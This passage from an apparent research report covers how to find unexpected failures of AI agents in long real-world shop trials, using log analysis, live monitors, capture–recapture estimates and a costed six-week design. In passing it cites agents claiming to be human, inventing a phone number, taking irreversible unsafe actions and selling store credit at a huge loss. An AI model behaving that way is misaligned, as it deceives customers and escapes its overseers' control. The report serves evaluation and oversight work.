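Agents should also keep their own notes throughout the run. If the organisers tidy the notes or wipe them weekly, they prevent failures that depend on an old mistake. Running several agents also lets mistakes spread between them. In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. An extra agent with a different job or model probably adds more variety than another copy of the first, since Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

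Participants get bored, as Anthropic's staff did before the company handed Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. Designers can recruit a second group before the run starts and bring it in on a fixed date.

### Getting enough occurrences

Finding a failure that takes weeks to develop requires long runs, preferably several. If the failure develops in 10% of runs, five shops run by agents have a 41% chance of showing it at least once. The shops count as separate runs only if each agent has its own memory.

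Running all five shops on one model gives a better estimate of how often that model fails, but running a different model in each shop probably reveals more kinds of failure, because models can behave as differently as they did in Andon Labs' radio replays.

Models being compared should run at the same time. The Stockholm café seemed to do better after GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini, but Gemini had run it during the burst of publicity around its opening. Petersson concedes that this makes the two hard to compare.

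### Noticing what happened

The log has to contain enough for someone to recognise a failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends keeping the agent's inputs, every step of its loop and its final output, along with the grader's instructions and decision. It describes the agent's reasoning as especially important, because intentions often appear there before they show in the agent's actions. In a shop, the log should also include the till records, the emails as the recipients saw them, and everything the staff did on the agent's behalf.

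A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours to read a log of 100 million tokens, so readers have to choose which parts to read. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise reading some records by hand before automating anything. They suggest sampling records of different lengths, reading only the start and end of some, and taking extra samples of rare but important cases. Tasks that the agent finished suspiciously quickly are also worth reading, since it may have found an unintended shortcut.

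Keyword searches miss things that a reader would notice. When Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking exercises, they found that agents were refusing some steps. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many ways. A language model can search for meaning instead of particular words. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving it an "other" category and asking it to explain each use, so that it can report things that fit none of the researchers' categories.

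*BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment banking work, starts without preset categories for failures. A language model describes the earliest clear mistake in each failed run in its own words. People help group these descriptions into categories, and a model assigns each mistake to one of them. A search for surprises would also have to include successful runs, since the App Store agent invented its phone number in a run that succeeded.

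Staff can notice things that no log contains, such as a delivery that makes no sense for the kitchen. The baristas in Stockholm kept a shelf of odd purchases, but a one-line report form would be more useful to researchers because it records the time. The form should have a space to describe anything odd instead of a list of failures to tick.

### How well models search long logs

Models are much better at telling that a run failed than at finding where it went wrong. Even the best model Rahman and colleagues tested usually missed the first mistake in long software and computer-use runs, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.6, found it in only 7.2% of the software runs. Two people who did the same task agreed fairly well (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the task is at least somewhat well defined. The preprint still contains unfilled placeholders, so its figures may change.

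The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports similarly poor results from Who&When, another test of whether models can trace a failure to a particular step.

The models were often close, though. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of failed software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest, which would catch many of these near misses.

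False alarms can create a lot of extra reading for anyone searching weeks of shop records. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs but, judging from the published figures, also flagged about 55% of the sound ones. Suppose a shop's log has 1,000 stretches, 20 of which contain a failure. At the same rates, GPT-5.5 would flag about 16 of the 20 failures and 537 of the 980 sound stretches, so people would have to read more than half the log. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged far fewer sound runs but missed about two-thirds of the failed ones. For discovery, missed failures are worse than false alarms as long as the team can read everything that is flagged, because a missed failure may never be found.

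These runs had at most 200 steps, so models would probably do even worse at locating mistakes in the log of a six-week shop.

Some tools check a log against written rules instead. *AgentRx* (2026) describes one that derives rules from the agent's tools and policies, lists each violation with the evidence, and uses a model to identify the critical step. This should work well for an agent that breaks its employer's refund policy, but it would help less with behavior that no rule covers, such as two agents chatting all night about transcendence.

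### Estimating how many incidents the readers missed

Two people who read the same log separately can estimate how many incidents neither of them found. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists mark the animals in one catch, release them, and count how many marked ones are in the next catch.

Suppose one reader finds 18 incidents and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reader found 10 of the first reader's 18, or about 56%. If the second reader found the same share of all the incidents, the 15 are about 56% of the total:

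estimated total = 18 × 15 / 10 = 27.

Together they saw 18 + 15 − 10 = 23 different incidents, so about four remain unseen. With numbers this small, the true total could plausibly be from 23 to about 32.

The estimate assumes that the second reader is equally likely to find an incident whether or not the first reader found it. This is rarely quite true, because some incidents are obvious to everyone. If a log has 20 obvious incidents and 20 subtle ones, and each reader finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, then on average each reader would find 18, with 13 in common. The formula would give a total of about 25, when the true total is 40.

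Readers who compare notes, work from the same checklist or use the same scanning model will find too many of the same failures, which makes the log look more thoroughly read than it is. This is especially likely with two scanners built on one model. Dividing the log between readers makes it look less thoroughly read than it is, because they will find few or none of the same failures.

The readers also have to recognise when they have described the same incident. If they miss two of their ten matches, the estimate rises from 27 to about 34. And the method can't count anything missing from the log, such as a supplier's annoyed phone call to the staff.

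### The six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations, based on their App Store trial and a survey of earlier trials. They were mainly interested in what agents can do, so some of the advice is more useful for measuring an ability than for finding failures. The last column gives this report's judgement of how useful each recommendation is for finding failures.

| Recommendation | Reason | Main use |
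|---|---|---|
| State what is being measured and what success would show | Otherwise people draw different conclusions from the same result | Measurement |
| Record when, why and how people intervene | Readers need to know how much the agent did by itself | Measurement, with some use for discovery |
| Analyse the logs and publish them | Scores leave out inventions and workarounds, and outsiders can check the analysis or extend it | Discovery |
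| Monitor the agent live | Reading the log afterwards is too late to stop a harmful action | Discovery and limiting harm |
| Do dry runs first | Faults in the set-up can spoil the main result | Measurement |
| Report the cost | Agents often do better with more money, so readers need to know what a result cost | Measurement, and comparing methods |

The C compiler that Claude agents built shows why it matters to state what an experiment measures. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler well below professional standards. Both could be right, because it was unclear whether the project was testing the speed of development or the quality of the compiler. Designers looking for surprises can still name a main measure, as long as they also look for results it doesn't capture.

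A record of interventions helps researchers find unanticipated failures because it shows where people may have prevented one. It also lets readers see decisions they might dispute. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, attributed a software crash to the infrastructure rather than the agent, and they acknowledge that this was a judgement call.

For live monitoring, they suggest a second agent that watches the first and flags anything unusual. It should run on a different model, or it may share the first agent's blind spots.

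Dry runs can make discovery less likely. The team fixes whatever goes wrong, which may remove a fault that would have led the agent to do something revealing in the main run. Keeping and reading the dry-run logs takes little effort and avoids losing those failures.

### Surprise, supervision and consent

Each feature that makes an experiment more surprising also adds a possible cause for whatever happens. Five such features (several agents, real customers, long memory, outside platforms and a mid-run change of participants) can be switched on or off in 32 combinations, so testing each combination ten times would take 320 runs. It takes fewer runs to leave everything on in the live trial, copy the agent's state just before an interesting failure, and remove one feature at a time in replays. Petersson reports that models are also much less likely to suspect a simulation when they run in a copy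 of a real business, especially in the first few turns. During his talk, he asked an agent in a copy of the San Francisco shop whether it thought it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a very real store.

Supervision limits harm but can also prevent the failures researchers want to see. If a person rewrites an agent's bad email before it goes out, the mistake may never appear in the record. Holding the email and saving the original text keeps the evidence, but nobody learns how the recipient would have replied. Some close supervision is still hard to avoid. Of the 65 unsafe actions Rahman and colleagues found in their audit, 75% were irreversible, and the agent had acknowledged the risk in only 3%.

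Customers have a right to know that they are taking part in an experiment, but once they know, they may play with the agent instead of shopping normally. Hiding the AI would make their behaviour more natural, but it would also deceive them. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that the shop is an AI experiment without inviting them to break it, and to choose a building where most people will use the shop to buy lunch.

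### A six-week shop and its simulated copy

This design is a proposal, and its prices are rough assumptions. Two identical small shops open in separate office buildings, neither of which belongs to an AI company. The agents running them use the same model and scaffold but have separate memories. Both are told to run a profitable shop, obey the law and treat people fairly. They also receive accurate information about their suppliers and how their messages are delivered, since false information may have contributed to Claudius's claim to be human.

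A separate team builds a simulated copy of the shops in which language models play the customers and suppliers. The team runs the simulation 20 times for six simulated weeks and files the logs before the first real sale, so that events in the real shops can't influence the simulation. Independent experts also seal their predictions before that sale. A company that already sells customer-service agents agrees to search its own logs later for any problems found in the trial.

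| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trading balance | $1,500 per shop | $3,000 |
| Space and equipment | $2,000 per shop | $4,000 |
| Running the two agents | 1,008 hours each at about $3 | $6,000 |
| Restocking and supervision | 420 hours at $50 | $21,000 |
| Reserve for refunds and claims | Fixed sum | $3,500 |
| Building the simulation | 150 hours at $50 | $7,500 |
| Simulated runs | 20 at $100 | $2,000 |
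| Replays of incidents | 500 at $2 | $1,000 |
| Log reading | 240 hours at $50 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | | **$60,000** |

The App Store agent cost $3 an hour after it had cut its own spending. About two-thirds of the budget pays for people's time.

**Participants.** Each shop starts with the people on half of its building's floors. People on the other floors join in week three at one shop and week five at the other. If new kinds of failure appear when the newcomers join at both shops, the newcomers are a more likely cause than the age of the agents' notes.

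**Consent.** Customers learn from a sign and the first chat message that an AI runs the shop, that researchers keep the messages, and that they can buy things without chatting. Customers can ask the researchers not to quote them. Three suppliers agree beforehand to deal with the agents.

The agent in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom had $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. In this design, the limit is $50 per purchase. A person approves any larger purchase, even one that looks foolish, unless it is illegal or dangerous. A purchase limit would not have stopped the agent that sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, so the till also limits each customer's credit to $100. If the agent writes to someone who has not agreed to take part, software holds the message until a person releases it.

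**Log review.** A scanner running on a different model monitors both shops live and alerts the supervisor. Afterwards, two readers work separately, each spending 60 hours on the shops and 60 on the simulated runs. They read the conversations with customers, the logs from the hours around each staff report and a random sample of the rest. They then use capture–recapture to estimate how many incidents they both missed. An incident counts as serious if it costs someone more than $20, breaks a law, leads someone to act on false information or forces staff to step in.

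**Stopping rules.** A shop closes for good if anyone is hurt or the agent discloses private information. It pauses if the live monitor fails for an hour or the agent threatens someone. Staff save the agent's full state before every pause. The trial ends after six weeks even if nothing interesting has happened, because a team that keeps going until it sees something strange will nearly always find it.

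After the trial, the team replays up to 20 serious incidents 25 times each. Suppose the readers have found 12 serious kinds of failure in the shops. The table gives the results that would most clearly support each view.

| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| The simulation, the sealed lists and the company's earlier logs each contain three or fewer of the 12, and most of the 12 recur in replays | Open-ended trials find failures nobody would have listed |
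| The simulation had already shown at least ten of the 12 | Controlled evaluations would find the same failures for less |
| The company's logs or public reports from before the opening contain at least ten of the 12 | Ordinary commercial use finds them anyway |

The second and third results could both occur, in which case the shops would have added little to either method. If the simulation reproduces a failure only after its builders have heard about it, that failure doesn't count in the simulation's favour.

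With the reading time shared equally, the shops cost $43,500 and the simulation $15,500. If the shops revealed 12 kinds of failure, they would cost about $3,600 per kind, and the simulation would be cheaper per kind if it found at least five. But a business might still prefer the shops if the simulation missed the expensive failures.

The simulation will probably also show failures that occurred in neither shop. That would be only weak evidence that the simulation is unrealistic, because the absence of a failure in two shops rules out only failure rates above about 78% per run.
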